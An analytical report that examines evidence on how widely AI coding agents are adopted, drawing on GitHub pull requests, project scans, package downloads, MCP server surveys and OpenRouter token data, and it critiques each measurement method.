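GitHub describes the remaining pull requests as "without detected agent involvement" and does not claim that people wrote them. About 79% of these change more than one file, compared with 87% of those started by agents. Some will come from conventional bots, such as those that update the outside packages a project depends on. These bots opened 7.4% of the public pull requests in Amplifying's December sample. At the same rate, they would account for about 20 million of GitHub's September total.

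The increase of up to 75 million pull requests could change the agents' share considerably, depending on who opened them. If agents that GitHub failed to detect opened them all, agents opened at least 185 million of the 275 million pull requests, or 67%. If undetected agents opened half of them, the share was about 54%. Both figures would be higher if undetected agents also opened some of the 90 million in March.

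Undetected agents seem more likely to explain much of the increase, because human work rarely grows that fast in six months. Agents running on developers' own computers are an obvious source of such pull requests. Louis Abraham's vocabulary analysis is weak evidence for this too, since 45% of 165 million is 74 million, almost exactly the increase. But he could sample only public pull requests, so the match could easily be a coincidence. People may also be opening more pull requests themselves, perhaps because agents have taken over other parts of their work. GitHub's published totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

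### Samples of public pull requests

Outsiders can check only public pull requests. AI World (2026) found that, across a million repositories of critical open-source software, the share of pull requests crediting an agent as a co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026.

Amplifying instead takes the most recent public pull requests from any project on GitHub and checks each for an agent's mark. It found marks on 21% of 600 pull requests in its August 2026 edition and on 17.8% of 1,990 in its December edition. The latest pull requests in the August sample date from 10 June, so that figure is older than the edition date suggests.

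For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share found and n is the sample size. This gives 21% ± 3.3 points for the first sample and 17.8% ± 1.7 points for the second. The difference is 3.2 ± 3.7 points, so the apparent fall could be due to chance.

The real uncertainty is larger because these samples are not random. Amplifying reports that Claude Code marked 17.5% of all public pull requests on one day at the end of November. Combined with its count of 1.9 million marked pull requests a week, this implies about 11 million public pull requests a week, or roughly 1,100 a minute. The December sample came from two windows, so each covered only about a minute of activity. If one user's script opened 50 marked pull requests in that time, it would add 2.5 percentage points to the result. The latest window also fell on a Sunday, while 10 June was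 a Wednesday.

The full-day figure is close to the sample's 16.9% for Claude Code, which suggests that the short windows caused little error in this case. The sample looks less reliable for other agents, which add only 0.9 points, because Codex's 286,000 pull requests a week would alone be about 2.6% of the public total. Copilot's agent and Jules have nearly disappeared from Amplifying's data, but this matters less because the two would add only about 0.3 points at their August volumes.

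Amplifying also counts marked pull requests in repositories that use any of 32 programming languages. By this method, the share was 22% in July and 30.1% in October. The October figure could be consistent with 17.8% in late November if about 41% of public pull requests were in other repositories and none of those had an agent's mark, which seems a lot to assume. The language counts suggest that agents' public share was rising in the second half of 2026, but the two small samples show no increase.

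## The share of software projects that use agents

A script that opens 50 pull requests can noticeably change an agent's share of all pull requests. Counting projects avoids this problem because each project counts once, no matter how much work its agents do. Robbes and colleagues have repeatedly scanned about 130,000 GitHub projects for signs of agents. By their conservative estimate, the share with such signs doubled from 16% in October 2025 to 32% in May 2026. Among projects created after August 2025, the share had reached 72% by April 2026.

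### What makes a project an adopter

The team's main study, *Agentic Much?*, combines four kinds of evidence. The researchers download the list of files in each project and look for names that agents use, such as CLAUDE.md or the folder .cursor/. They also read the project's .gitignore file, which lists files to keep out of the shared history. If .gitignore lists CLAUDE.md, someone has probably used Claude Code on the project, even though CLAUDE.md itself isn't public.

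They then search all commits since January 2025 for agents' names among the authors and co-authors. Lastly, they check pull requests for branch names and labels that agents use. When a pull request matches, they mark its author's commits as agent-assisted and look for them in the project's main history, including after a squash merge. This recovers work by agents such as Codex, whose names rarely appear in their commits. They count a project as an adopter if it has any one of these traces.

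In the original study's February 2026 run, 15,467 of the 28,418 adopters (54%) had a configuration file or an entry in the ignore list. This contradicts Khosravani and Mockus, who describe the study's method as centred on pull requests and unable to detect agents that leave only configuration files.

To look for false positives, the team inspected about 400 each of the files, commits and pull requests that their search had flagged. They found eight clear mistakes among the commits, one among the pull requests and none among the files, plus a few dozen borderline cases. However, they sampled only projects with traces in both files and commits, so the check didn't cover projects with a single trace, which are more likely to be false adopters.

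### Which projects the sample includes

The researchers chose projects with at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, not counting blank lines and comments. They excluded forks, which are copies of other projects, and any project without a commit in the previous three months. Of the hundreds of millions of projects on GitHub, 130,621 met these criteria on 29 August 2025.

The star requirement alone removes the vast majority of public projects, including most student exercises, personal scripts and small, little-known apps. The sample also leaves out private code, projects hosted on other sites and almost all work outside software.

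Many of the excluded public projects are both small and new, so it is hard to tell whether they use agents more or less than the others. In the February run, 6.9% of the smallest tenth of projects had agent files or ignore-list entries, compared with 15.9% of the largest tenth. This suggests that adoption would be lower among even smaller projects. But the share was 26.4% in the youngest tenth and 8.0% in the oldest.

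### Results from October 2025 to May 2026

The team publishes two estimates for each run. The conservative one counts only projects with a detected trace, while the high one adds a guess at how many adopters left no trace.

| Run | Projects | Conservative estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 129,134 | 15.85% | 22.60% |
| 21 February 2026 | 128,018 | 22.20% | 28.66% |
| Early April 2026 | 127,670 | 26.46% | 32.89% |
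| End of May 2026 | not stated | 31.63% | 38.23% |
| Early April 2026, new projects only | 12,794 | 71.83% | 76.15% |

Robbes and colleagues also give a range of 15 to 19% for mid-October 2025, two weeks before the first run in the table. The figures for new projects, and the April figures for older ones, come from a companion paper by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*. It dates both the download of the list of new projects and the end of the commit data to 4 April 2025. The year must be a misprint for 2026, since none of these projects existed before 29 August 2025 and the paper's charts run to April 2026.

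The method changed slightly between the first two runs. In October, the team searched the commits of only 15,783 of the projects without agent files, according to an earlier version of *Agentic Much?*. They found agents in 8.64% of these and applied that rate to the rest. In February, they searched all the projects without agent files. Their list of tools also grew from 48 to 63, so better detection may explain a little of the increase.

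The conservative estimate rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month between October and February, then by about 3.1 points a month until early April. It rose by about 2.8 points a month from then until the end of May, assuming the sample had not changed. The May figure comes from a footnote that gives no breakdown.

These figures are close to a running total of projects that have ever used an agent. If a developer tried Claude Code in March 2025 and signed a single commit, the project still counts as an adopter in May 2026. The estimate could therefore keep rising even if many projects had stopped using agents.

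The sample of older projects also becomes less representative over time because it excludes new ones. Combining both groups from the April run gives 42,973 adopters among 140,464 projects, or 30.6%, about four percentage points more than for the older projects alone. The combined group still leaves out projects that existed before the end of August 2025 but reached the size and activity thresholds later.

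### Estimating the adopters that left no trace

The high estimate for new projects starts with the 7,680 that have an agent file or an ignore-list entry. Of these, 5,624 (73.23%) also have agent traces in their commits or pull requests. Of the 5,114 projects with neither a file nor an entry, 1,510 (29.53%) have such traces. Counting only the adopters the team detected gives 7,680 + 1,510 = 9,190, the conservative estimate of 71.83%.

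Some of the other 3,604 projects may use agents without showing it. A developer might keep the configuration in a separate repository, for example, and turn off commit signatures. To estimate how many adopters have no files, the researchers assume that 73.23% of them have commit traces, the same as for projects with files:

**5,114 × 0.2953 ÷ 0.7323 ≈ 2,062**

This adds 552 hidden adopters to the 1,510 detected ones and raises the total to about 9,742, or 76.15%.

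The assumption is that sharing configuration files has no bearing on whether a project's commits show agent use. But someone who keeps the files private might well turn off signatures too. The projects with only an ignore-list entry offer a test of this, because they use agents, or at least plan to, but don't share the files. Of the 1,511 new projects in this group, 883 (58%) have commit traces, compared with 77% of the projects with visible files.

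If adopters without any files or entries resemble this group, the high estimate is too low. The table shows how the result changes with the share of these adopters assumed to have commit traces.

| Assumed share with commit traces | Adopters without files or entries | Adoption among all new projects |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,510 | 72% |
| 73% (the paper's assumption) | 2,062 | 76% |
| 58% (as in ignore-list-only projects) | 2,584 | 80% |
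| 40% | 3,775 | 90% |

The same correction matters more for older projects. Only 49% of those with just an ignore-list entry have commit traces, and using this rate raises the high estimate from 33% to 39%.

The "conservative" estimate could also be too high, so it is not a strict lower bound on use. It counts every project with an agent file or ignore-list entry as an adopter, but 2,056 of the new ones have no commit traces. Some of their developers may have set up an agent and never used it, or copied an ignore list from another project. If none of the 2,056 used agents, adoption among new projects would be 56%. The same assumption for older projects would give 21%.

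### How much of the work agents do

For each adopter, the team calculates the share of commits since the first sign of an agent that are agent-assisted. They exclude ordinary bots and routine commits such as merges. Among projects with visible agent files, this share exceeds 20% in 41.2% of new projects and 21.1% of older ones.

| Agent-assisted share of commits | New projects with agent files | Older projects with agent files |
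|---|---|---|
| None detected | 23.0% | 31.5% |
| Under 1% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| 1–5% | 13.4% | 17.9% |
| 5–20% | 15.6% | 22.6% |
| Over 20% | 41.2% | 21.1% |

This comparison understates the difference between new and older projects because it leaves out non-adopters, which are far more common among older projects. Robbes and colleagues also publish the rates for adopters that they detected only through ignore lists or commits. Combining these rates suggests that agents assist more than 20% of commits in roughly 27% of all new projects and 4.6% of all older ones. Adoption is 2.7 times as common among new projects, while heavy use is about six times as common. These estimates are approximate because the published rates exclude projects with fewer than ten commits since adoption.

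The researchers suspect that the real shares are higher, especially in new projects. The median commit with no sign of an agent added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in new ones, while the median agent-assisted commit added 30 and 42. They consider it implausible that people would add nearly three times as many lines per commit in new projects, and suggest that many of the supposedly human commits came from agents that left no identifying trace.

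Another possible explanation is that developers write more code per commit when they start a project than when they maintain one. A comparison with projects that were equally young in 2023, before agents were common, would help separate the two effects. The paper does not make this comparison, and it says its explanation needs further study.

### Why new projects may not be typical

A project created after August 2025 had at most seven months to attract 10 stars and reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. Agents make it easier to write that much code quickly, so projects that use them may be more likely to meet these thresholds. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

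For example, suppose 1,000 projects start in the same month and half of them use agents. If 20% of the projects with agents reach the thresholds in time but only 10% of the others do, the sample will contain 100 projects with agents and 50 without. Measured adoption will then be 67% instead of 50%.

The data are consistent with such an effect. Of the youngest projects, 71.6% had agent files or ignore-list entries, compared with 44.2% of those about half a year old. Selection would have been strongest among the youngest projects, because they had only a few weeks to reach 100 commits. But adoption was also growing rapidly in early 2026, which would produce the same pattern without any selection.

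Many of the new projects are about agents. Topic labels such as "mcp", "ai-agents", "agent-skills" and "claude-code" are much more common among them than among older projects. People who build tools for agents are unusually likely to use agents. In the February data for older projects, adoption was between about 40% and 80% for topics such as "agent", "llm" and "mcp", compared with an average of 22.2%.

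The companion paper doesn't report adoption with projects about agents excluded. For the remaining new projects to match the 26.46% adoption rate of older ones, about 62% of all new projects would have to be about agents, and all of those would have to use agents. That share seems too high for the choice of topics to explain the whole gap.

A few prolific people also affect the count. One developer owns 110 of the new projects with agent traces, more than Microsoft has in the sample. These are only about 1.2% of the adopting projects, so removing them would barely change the adoption rate. But because one person can own many projects, the number of adopting projects is not the number of independent decisions to use an agent.

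The 72% is therefore a reasonable estimate for popular, fast-growing public projects in spring 2026, and probably too high for new software in general.

### Configuration files as evidence of use

Khosravani and Mockus found 21,078 projects with Claude files in World of Code, and 13,407 of them (63.6%) also had commits with Claude's signature. Robbes and colleagues got similar results with a wider search that covers all agents and includes pull requests. Among projects with visible agent files in their April run, 68% of older projects, up from 58% in October, and 77% of new ones also had commit traces. This suggests that at least two thirds of projects with agent files have used an agent, though possibly only once.

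Robbes and colleagues obtained similar results with a wider search that covers all agents and includes pull requests. Among projects with visible agent files, 68% of older ones and 77% of new ones also had commit traces in the April run. The figure for older projects was 58% in October. This suggests that at least two thirds of projects with agent files have used an agent, though possibly only once.

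The lack of a configuration file is weak evidence that a project doesn't use agents. Of the 27,150 older projects with commit traces of agent use in the April run, 55% had neither an agent file nor an ignore-list entry, so a survey based only on files would miss them. It would also miss 21% of the new projects with such traces. A contributor can run an agent on a project without adding any instructions for it, particularly if the other contributors don't use one.

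Configuration files are also a poor guide to how much a project uses agents. In the February data, the agent-assisted share of a project's commits had almost no correlation with the number of these files (−0.016) or the number of edits to them (0.064), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

Some files don't identify which agent a project uses. OpenAI's Codex introduced AGENTS.md, but 24 agents supported it by June 2026, so *Agentic Much?* puts projects with this file in a generic category. Khosravani and Mockus instead attribute all 134,810 AGENTS.md entries in their data to Codex. Adding up the figures for individual agents overcounts adopters, because a third of adopting projects use more than one agent. In the February data, 26,883 projects with a known adoption date accounted for 42,060 tool adoptions, so the sum would be 56% too high.

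The largest number in the World of Code census, 888,177 occurrences of Claude configuration files, counts file versions rather than adopters, which makes it the easiest to misread. The archive stores a new version of a file whenever its content changes, so a team that edits CLAUDE.md 30 times contributes 30 versions but is still one adopter. A project can also have many Claude files, since the .claude/ folder holds separate files for settings and other purposes.

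The 888,177 occurrences include 386,496 distinct versions, an average of about 18 for each of the 21,078 projects. The median project has three, and the most heavily edited has 5,820. Khosravani and Mockus therefore recommend measuring adoption by the number of projects.

Their comparison between snapshots doesn't follow this advice. They report that Copilot's configuration files more than doubled, from 92,276 in December 2024 to 211,166 in April 2026. But elsewhere they give 92,276 as the number of projects with a Copilot file and 211,166 as the number of file occurrences. If projects averaged about 2.3 occurrences each, the change of unit could explain the whole increase.

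## Package downloads and registries of agent tools

Package registries such as npm and PyPI count downloads of coding agents and of the MCP servers that give agents extra tools. These counts include downloads by people who work on private code, whereas commits and configuration files reveal agents only in public projects. Downloads are therefore one of the few public traces of agent use inside companies. Their main weakness is that they don't track the number of users, since one person can cause hundreds of downloads or none.

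### What a download count records

npm adds one download each time it successfully delivers a package file, according to npm's *numeric precision matters*, a post on the registry's discontinued blog. The count does not separate people from machines. Build servers, which test a project after each change, add to it. So do mirrors, which copy packages for others to download, and robots that fetch every package for analysis. Repeat installations mostly don't count, because a computer usually keeps a copy of the package in a cache. npm warns that the total is not the number of users.

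PyPI's more detailed public log lists the time of each download, the package version and the program that installed it. But PyPI doesn't show download counts on its own pages, partly because they are highly inaccurate, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*.

Suppose ten developers each install a package once and then use their cached copies, adding ten downloads in total. If their project also runs 50 automated builds a day, each on a fresh machine without a cache, the builds add 350 downloads a week. After a year, the package has about 18,200 downloads and the same ten users.

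### How far automation, mirrors and caches distort the count

Automated builds made up 27% of PyPI downloads on one day, according to a conference slide discussed in the forum thread *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration*. One of the speakers had remembered the figure as more than 80%. The monthly share ranged from 10 to 30% for Wagtail, a tool for building websites, and from 20 to 50% for FastAPI, a framework for web services.

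These figures depend on the installer reporting that it is running in an automated build. Only pip and uv, the two most popular Python installers, seem to do this. They handled 96% of downloads on one day in 2025, so the figures can't miss much automation because of other installers. However, pip and uv may not recognise every build system.

Mirrors matter much less overall. Bandersnatch, PyPI's official mirroring program, made only 0.23% of the downloads that day. For a rarely used package, however, mirrors can account for most of the count, because each one copies every new version whether or not anyone uses it. If 50 mirrors copy a package that has four releases in a week, it gets 200 downloads before a single person installs it. By comparison, most packages on npm and PyPI had fewer than 350 downloads a week in February 2020, according to *SpellBound* (2020), a study of malicious packages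 with misleading names. *What I learned about PyPi from maintaining an Open-Source Package* reports 2,100 downloads with mirrors and 861 without, so mirrors made up 59% of the total.

Mirrors can also hide use, since they don't report the downloads people make from them. According to PyPI Stats, a website that publishes download counts, mirrors probably hide downloads of common packages and inflate those of rare ones, by amounts that are hard to measure. The same is true of caches, and none of these sources measures their effect.

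Frequent releases raise download counts because they make cached copies out of date. One participant in the forum thread compares Ruff and flake8, two programs that check Python code, and says Ruff gets disproportionately many downloads because it has new releases so often. This matters for coding agents, which also have frequent releases.

Researchers can remove some of the noise from PyPI's data by filtering by installer. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), an experiment on whether signs of popularity increase downloads, uses such a filter to exclude known bots and compares medians because the means are volatile. But filters can go out of date. In the packaging guide's example, pytest, a testing tool, had 26.2 million downloads in 30 days, of which 24.3 million (93%) came through pip. By 2025, uv handled 23% of all PyPI downloads, so counting only pip would have excluded many real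 users.

Download counts for the same package can also differ between counters. PyPI Stats leaves out known mirrors by default, while the rival site Pepy gives higher numbers, according to lesteve's *PyPI in the face*. For npm, the total can depend on the length of the period requested. In TanStack's *npm stats the right way*, a single request for a library's whole history returned about 585 million downloads, while requests for shorter periods added up to 744 million. The post says that 27% of the data was missing, but the missing 159 million downloads are 21% of the full total.

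### How MCP servers work

*MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent connects to an MCP server. A developer lists the servers in a configuration file. The agent's host program, such as Claude Desktop or Cursor, reads the file and connects to each server. Each server then describes in ordinary language its tools and the input they need. The model reads these descriptions and chooses a tool, which the server runs.

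A server for GitHub, for example, offers tools that read a bug report, fetch a file and open a pull request. An agent can use them to turn a bug report into a proposed fix without a person copying anything between programs.

Download counts cover only some servers. A server that runs on the user's own computer often comes as a package from npm or PyPI. When the server runs on the provider's machines, the agent connects to a web address, so there is nothing to download. An agent that starts each task on a fresh machine may install its servers each time, in which case the count reflects the number of tasks as well as the number of users.

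### Stein's survey of public agent tools

Stein began with 73,338 possible MCP servers from GitHub and Smithery, a registry that also hosts servers. He removed duplicates and projects with no stars, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard entries that were not servers or did not clearly describe their tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

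Only 3,854 of the servers could be matched to download data from npm or PyPI, so the results on use cover 20% of the servers and 24% of the tools. The other servers may run remotely or directly from their source code, and the download data don't measure how much people use them.

Monthly downloads of the matched servers rose 175-fold, from 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, while the number of public tools grew 36-fold. Automated builds alone could hardly explain this increase, but downloads started from a very low base because MCP was only two months old in January 2025.

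Stein sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read or search for data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. Action tools made up only 36% of all published tools, so counting published tools would have missed much of the shift.

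The "action" category includes tools with very different consequences, from editing a file to sending money. Stein also rated the occupations that the tools support by how much a worker's decisions affect other people or the employer's finances and reputation. Most action tools supported occupations in the middle of the range, such as computer systems administration.

### Do people agree with the automatic labels?

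Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the labels used in these results. To check them, Stein asked 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning to label samples of 100 servers or tools without seeing the model's labels. He reports how often their labels matched the model's, and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters and is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

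The last column of the table gives the agreement a person would reach by always choosing the model's most common label, calculated from the overall share of each label in Stein's data.

| Label | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa | Always choosing the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task domain of a server | 78% | 0.32 | 68% |
| Task domain of a tool | 74% | 0.57 | 67% |
| Perception, reasoning or action, for a tool | 81% | 0.7 | 51% |
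| Narrow or general purpose, for a server | 72% | 0.3 | about 79% |

Agreement on the action label is 30 points above this simple baseline, the largest margin of any label. Agreement on task domain is only slightly higher than if every tool had been called software. Agreement on whether a tool is general-purpose, meaning that it works in open settings such as the web, is lower than if people had answered "narrow" every time. Stein's finding that general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads is therefore much less reliable than his finding about action tools.

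Even the action result depends on how the tools on a few servers are labelled. The 13 most popular servers on npm, 1% of those with npm data, received 79.3% of npm downloads. On PyPI, the top 13 received 42.9%. Mislabelling the tools on one of these servers could shift the overall share noticeably, while errors on thousands of obscure servers would barely change it. Checking these 26 servers by hand would be more useful than labelling another random sample.

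### One install, every tool

Stein's data show server installations, not calls to individual tools, so he counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. This gives more weight to servers with many tools.

Suppose a browser server has 15 action tools and 5 perception tools, while a search server has 2 perception tools. If each has 100 installations, Stein's method counts 1,500 uses of action tools and 700 of perception tools, so the action share is 68%. If each installation counted as one use, split equally among the server's tools, the share would be 37.5%. The true share could be higher or lower than either, because some people might use the browser server only to read pages and others might click through hundreds of forms.

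The rise from 27% to 65% is therefore good evidence that developers increasingly install servers that can act, but weaker evidence that agents spend more of their time acting.

Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 for older servers and in February 2026 for newer ones. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied the version histories of 515 servers and found that developers had modified or removed 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version. The average number of tools per server also grew. If some servers in Stein's data had only data-reading tools in 2024 and gained action tools later, his method overstates the early action share and understates the increase.

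### Where the downloads come from

The study's country figures rely on the internet addresses that requested packages from PyPI. Stein had no such data for npm. He had location data for 528 servers with action tools, out of 11,174, and only up to October 2025.

The paper's figures are inconsistent. The US share of downloads is about half in the summary and 57% in the conclusion. China's share is about 5% in the text but 11% in a table comparing the study with others. The number of downloads with a location is 11.91 million in one passage and 6.73 million in another.

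Part of the difference for China could arise because the table covers all types of tools, while the text describes only servers with action tools. As for the US figures, 6.73 million is 57% of 11.91 million, so the smaller number might be the count of US downloads, although the paper labels it as the worldwide total.

Even a consistent figure would show where machines are, not their users. A developer in Brazil who runs an agent in a Virginia data centre adds a US download. Singapore's share is 5%, the same as the lower figure for China, which probably reflects data centres more than the number of developers there. The figures for China are also likely to understate use. Stein notes that PyPI's users are mostly Western and that people in other regions may get packages elsewhere.

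### Software tools and everything else

By Stein's count, 90% of server downloads were for software development and other IT work. To test whether npm and PyPI exaggerate this share, he compared it with the uses Smithery recorded between January and August 2025. Smithery also counts uses of servers that run remotely, which leave no download. He reports that software tools made up 80% of those uses and concludes that the downloads are slightly biased towards developers.

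The bias could be larger, because the paper's detailed table gives software's share of uses on Smithery as 65% or 75%, depending on whether it counts servers or tools, while the text gives 80%. Across these figures, work outside software would account for 20 to 35% of uses on Smithery, two to three and a half times its share of server downloads. The gap is largest for science, which makes up 23% of server uses on Smithery but 3% of downloads. Smithery has its own audience, so these shares may not be typical either.

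Downloads may also miss more non-software work as products mature. An unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same in August. Office workers could then let an agent manage their calendars without installing a package. The first downloads were an early sign of this use, but a later fall in downloads would not have meant that people had lost interest.

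### Agent tools built with agents

Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of the new MCP servers from January 2025 and 62% of those from February 2026. He looked for co-author trailers, agent configuration files, bot accounts and mentions of AI tools within 30 days of a project's creation. Claude Code was the most likely agent for 69% of the servers with these signs. The February figure is consistent with the 72% that Robbes and colleagues found for new GitHub projects two months later.

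Mentions are a risky sign for this kind of project. A developer who writes "add setup instructions for Claude Code" may have written all the code by hand and be describing how to connect the server to Claude Code. Stein acknowledges that mentions carry the highest risk of false positives. In a subset of 197 projects, his method flagged 55, and mentions were the most common sign, appearing in 37 of them.

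Stein used this subset to estimate how much AI assistance his method misses. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, classified the introductory documents of 85 projects as AI-generated. His method had flagged 24 of these projects (28%), which he treats as evidence that it undercounts AI assistance.

But it had also flagged 28% of the other projects (31 of 112), the same share. The two methods agreed on 53.3% of the projects, and two unrelated methods with the same numbers of flags would agree on about 53.0%. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence of how many agent-built servers Stein missed. The reason may be that people often write a document with a chatbot but write the code with a coding agent or without AI.

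### From published servers to configured ones

Many published servers do not work. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 projects with remotely accessible servers once a week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. Their introduction describes 20.7% of the servers as unavailable, but that is the drop in percentage points, and 48% were not working by the last week.

A project's configuration is better evidence of demand for a server than the server's existence. Tounoussi and colleagues built a dataset, MCP-Eco, that links servers to the public projects that list them. They gathered 78,302 candidate servers from directories, package registries and code searches. They also found 16,165 projects that seemed to use MCP, and searched each for twelve common configuration files.

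These files contained 9,200 entries for servers. The researchers matched 5,975 of them (65%) to a candidate by package name, web address or server name. For example, RedisInsight, a database tool, has a public file that lists the GitHub server. The dataset connects this entry to the server's tools and to both projects' development histories.

Counting the projects that list a server in their configuration has two advantages over counting downloads. Each project counts once, even if its automated builds download the package a thousand times. The configuration can also reveal remote servers, which don't need to be downloaded.

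After removing duplicates, 5,138 matched project-server pairs remain. Even if every pair involved a different server, only 6.6% of the candidates would appear in the configurations. The proportion of unused servers is uncertain, because many people keep their configuration on their own computers and many candidates may not be servers. Stein kept only 26% of his own candidates, although some of those he removed were duplicates or had no stars.

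Tounoussi and colleagues have not yet measured how often their matches are correct. They also caution that a configuration entry does not show that an agent ever called the server. MCP-Eco can therefore indicate which tools projects choose, but not how much they use them.

Headline figures for MCP often count downloads of its software development kit, a library for building programs that use the protocol. Builder Radar's newsletter *Week of August 23, 2026* (2026), for example, reports 50.7 million weekly npm downloads of the kit. npm normally downloads such a library automatically with any package that requires it, so one person who installs five MCP servers may add several downloads of the kit.

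### Codex leads in downloads, Claude Code in pull requests

npm also distributes coding agents themselves. Amplifying (2026) tracks their weekly downloads, and its figures put Codex ahead of Claude Code. The ranking by public pull requests in Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) is the reverse.

| Weekly figure | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| npm downloads, four-week average to the week of 8 June 2026 | 10.3 million | 9.4 million |
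| npm downloads, four-week average to the week of 19 October 2026 | 16.7 million | 9.0 million |
| Public pull requests with the agent's mark, November 2026 edition | 293,000 | 1.7 million |

In the autumn, Codex had about 57 npm downloads for each marked pull request, while Claude Code had about five. This gap means that people installed or used the two agents differently, or that the agents marked their pull requests at different rates.

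The gap exists partly because the two agents reach users differently. Anthropic now recommends its own installer for Claude Code, and Amplifying's *Claude Code* (2026), a profile of the agent, notes that outsiders can't observe those installations. For Codex, npm is still the main channel that Amplifying tracks. Claude Code also signs its work by default, whereas Codex leaves no public mark when developers run it from the command line, according to Amplifying. Download counts therefore understate the use of Claude Code and pull request counts understate the use of Codex, so neither ranking shows which agent more people use.

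People who don't write software for a living may also install Codex without ever opening a pull request. Amplifying reports that, according to OpenAI, they make up about 20% of Codex users. That is too few to explain much of a tenfold difference.

The index also lists weekly npm downloads of 10.9 million for Codex and 8.2 million for Claude Code, but these figures are the same as in Amplifying's August edition. A reader who compared the two editions would wrongly conclude that downloads had not changed.

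Amplifying's samples of recent public pull requests are no better as a guide, because they seem to miss Codex. None of the 3,652 pull requests in its November sample carried Codex's mark.

### A fifteenfold increase in one week

Weekly downloads of a single agent can change too quickly to reflect the number of users. TickerTrends, a company that sells data on consumer trends, reported in its post *OpenAI Codex Surpasses Claude Code in Downloads Following April 30 Inflection* that Codex downloads rose by 1,397% to 86.1 million in the week to 3 May 2026, while Claude Code downloads fell by 38% to 7.2 million. These percentages imply that Claude Code had led by about 11.6 million to 5.8 million a week earlier.

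TickerTrends attributes the jump in downloads to a new version of Codex that could work toward a goal across several sessions, and treats the jump as a shift in what developers use. The timing fits, but the post includes no evidence that the extra downloads came from new users. A release also prompts existing users and automated systems to download the package again. A fault that made some machines download it repeatedly would also raise the count.

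Codex reached 130.5 million downloads in its busiest week that spring, but by early June its four-week average had fallen to 10.3 million. The peak was therefore useless as an estimate of regular demand, and Amplifying excludes some one-week spikes from its estimates for this reason. The drop doesn't prove that any users had left, since people need only one copy of each version.

Sudden falls can be just as misleading. In the week of 19 October, Amplifying lists 4 million downloads for Codex and 2.5 million for Claude Code. The four-week averages imply about 21 million and 11 million a week over the previous three weeks. Both agents are unlikely to have lost roughly four fifths of their downloads in the same week, so the figures probably cover only the first day or two. If so, the October averages in the table are too low for both agents.

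## API traffic and what companies disclose about it

Download counts don't show how much work an agent does. Model companies can tell, because an agent sends them a request every time it needs the model to choose the next step. These requests go through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and the companies log them to bill for the tokens. Their logs also cover agents that answer email or process invoices, whose work leaves no commits or pull requests.

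Outsiders rarely see logs of API traffic. The main exception is OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests from millions of users to more than 400 models from competing companies. In September 2026, 76.8% of its tokens belonged to responses that ended with the model calling a tool, up from 8.5% a year earlier. Agents' share of requests is much smaller than their share of tokens because their requests are unusually long.

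### What OpenRouter records

OpenRouter passes a user's prompt to a company that runs the model the user picked. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, describes the record that each request leaves. It includes the time, the model, the company that ran it, the number of tokens in the prompt and the reply, and whether the request used tools. The researchers did not see the text of the prompts or replies. They inferred users' locations from billing details, which can mislead when one company pays for staff in several countries.

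The record also gives the reason the response ended. Usually the model has finished its answer, but sometimes it stops to call a tool. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic tokens as those associated with responses that end in a tool call.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the temperature in Rome. The model's first response requests a weather tool and counts as agentic. The chatbot's program then runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, which replies with the temperature. This second response doesn't count as agentic, even though it belongs to the same task.

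The measure can therefore overcount or undercount agent use. It includes simple lookups that few people would call agent work, and it leaves out the last response of every agent task and any task that an agent completes without tools. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, analysed one engineer's use of Claude Code over ten weeks and found no tool calls in 46% of the tasks.

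Another gap could arise when a program describes its tools in the prompt and then looks for tool requests in the model's ordinary text. OpenRouter might record a response containing such a request as a finished answer.

The measure may have missed agents in early 2025. In *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025) compared OpenRouter's traffic from February to May 2025 with their own tests of agents. Requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 29,538 tokens on OpenRouter, about as long as the 27,538 their agent averaged with the same model. Yet by the measure, agentic tokens made up between 1% and 15% of OpenRouter's total in those months. This is weak evidence, since people also paste long documents into chats and Claude was only one of many models.

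OpenRouter separately records whether a request offered the model any tools. A shop's chatbot might send the description of its order-tracking tool with every request, even when the customer has only written "thanks". Counting these requests would measure how often tools are available, and the total could never be lower than the number of requests in which the model called a tool.

It is easy to confuse tools offered with tools called. Aubakirova and colleagues say they don't report tools offered, because OpenRouter began recording them only in September 2025. But they label one chart as a ranking of models by tools provided, then discuss it as a ranking by tools called.

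### Agentic tokens since January 2025

The table shows selected months from Borri and colleagues' data. The column for other tokens is total tokens minus agentic tokens.

| Month | All tokens (trillions) | Agentic tokens (trillions) | Other tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.23 | 0.01 | 2.22 | 0.3% |
| April 2025 | 8.29 | 0.60 | 7.69 | 7.2% |
| May 2025 | 9.86 | 1.51 | 8.35 | 15.4% |
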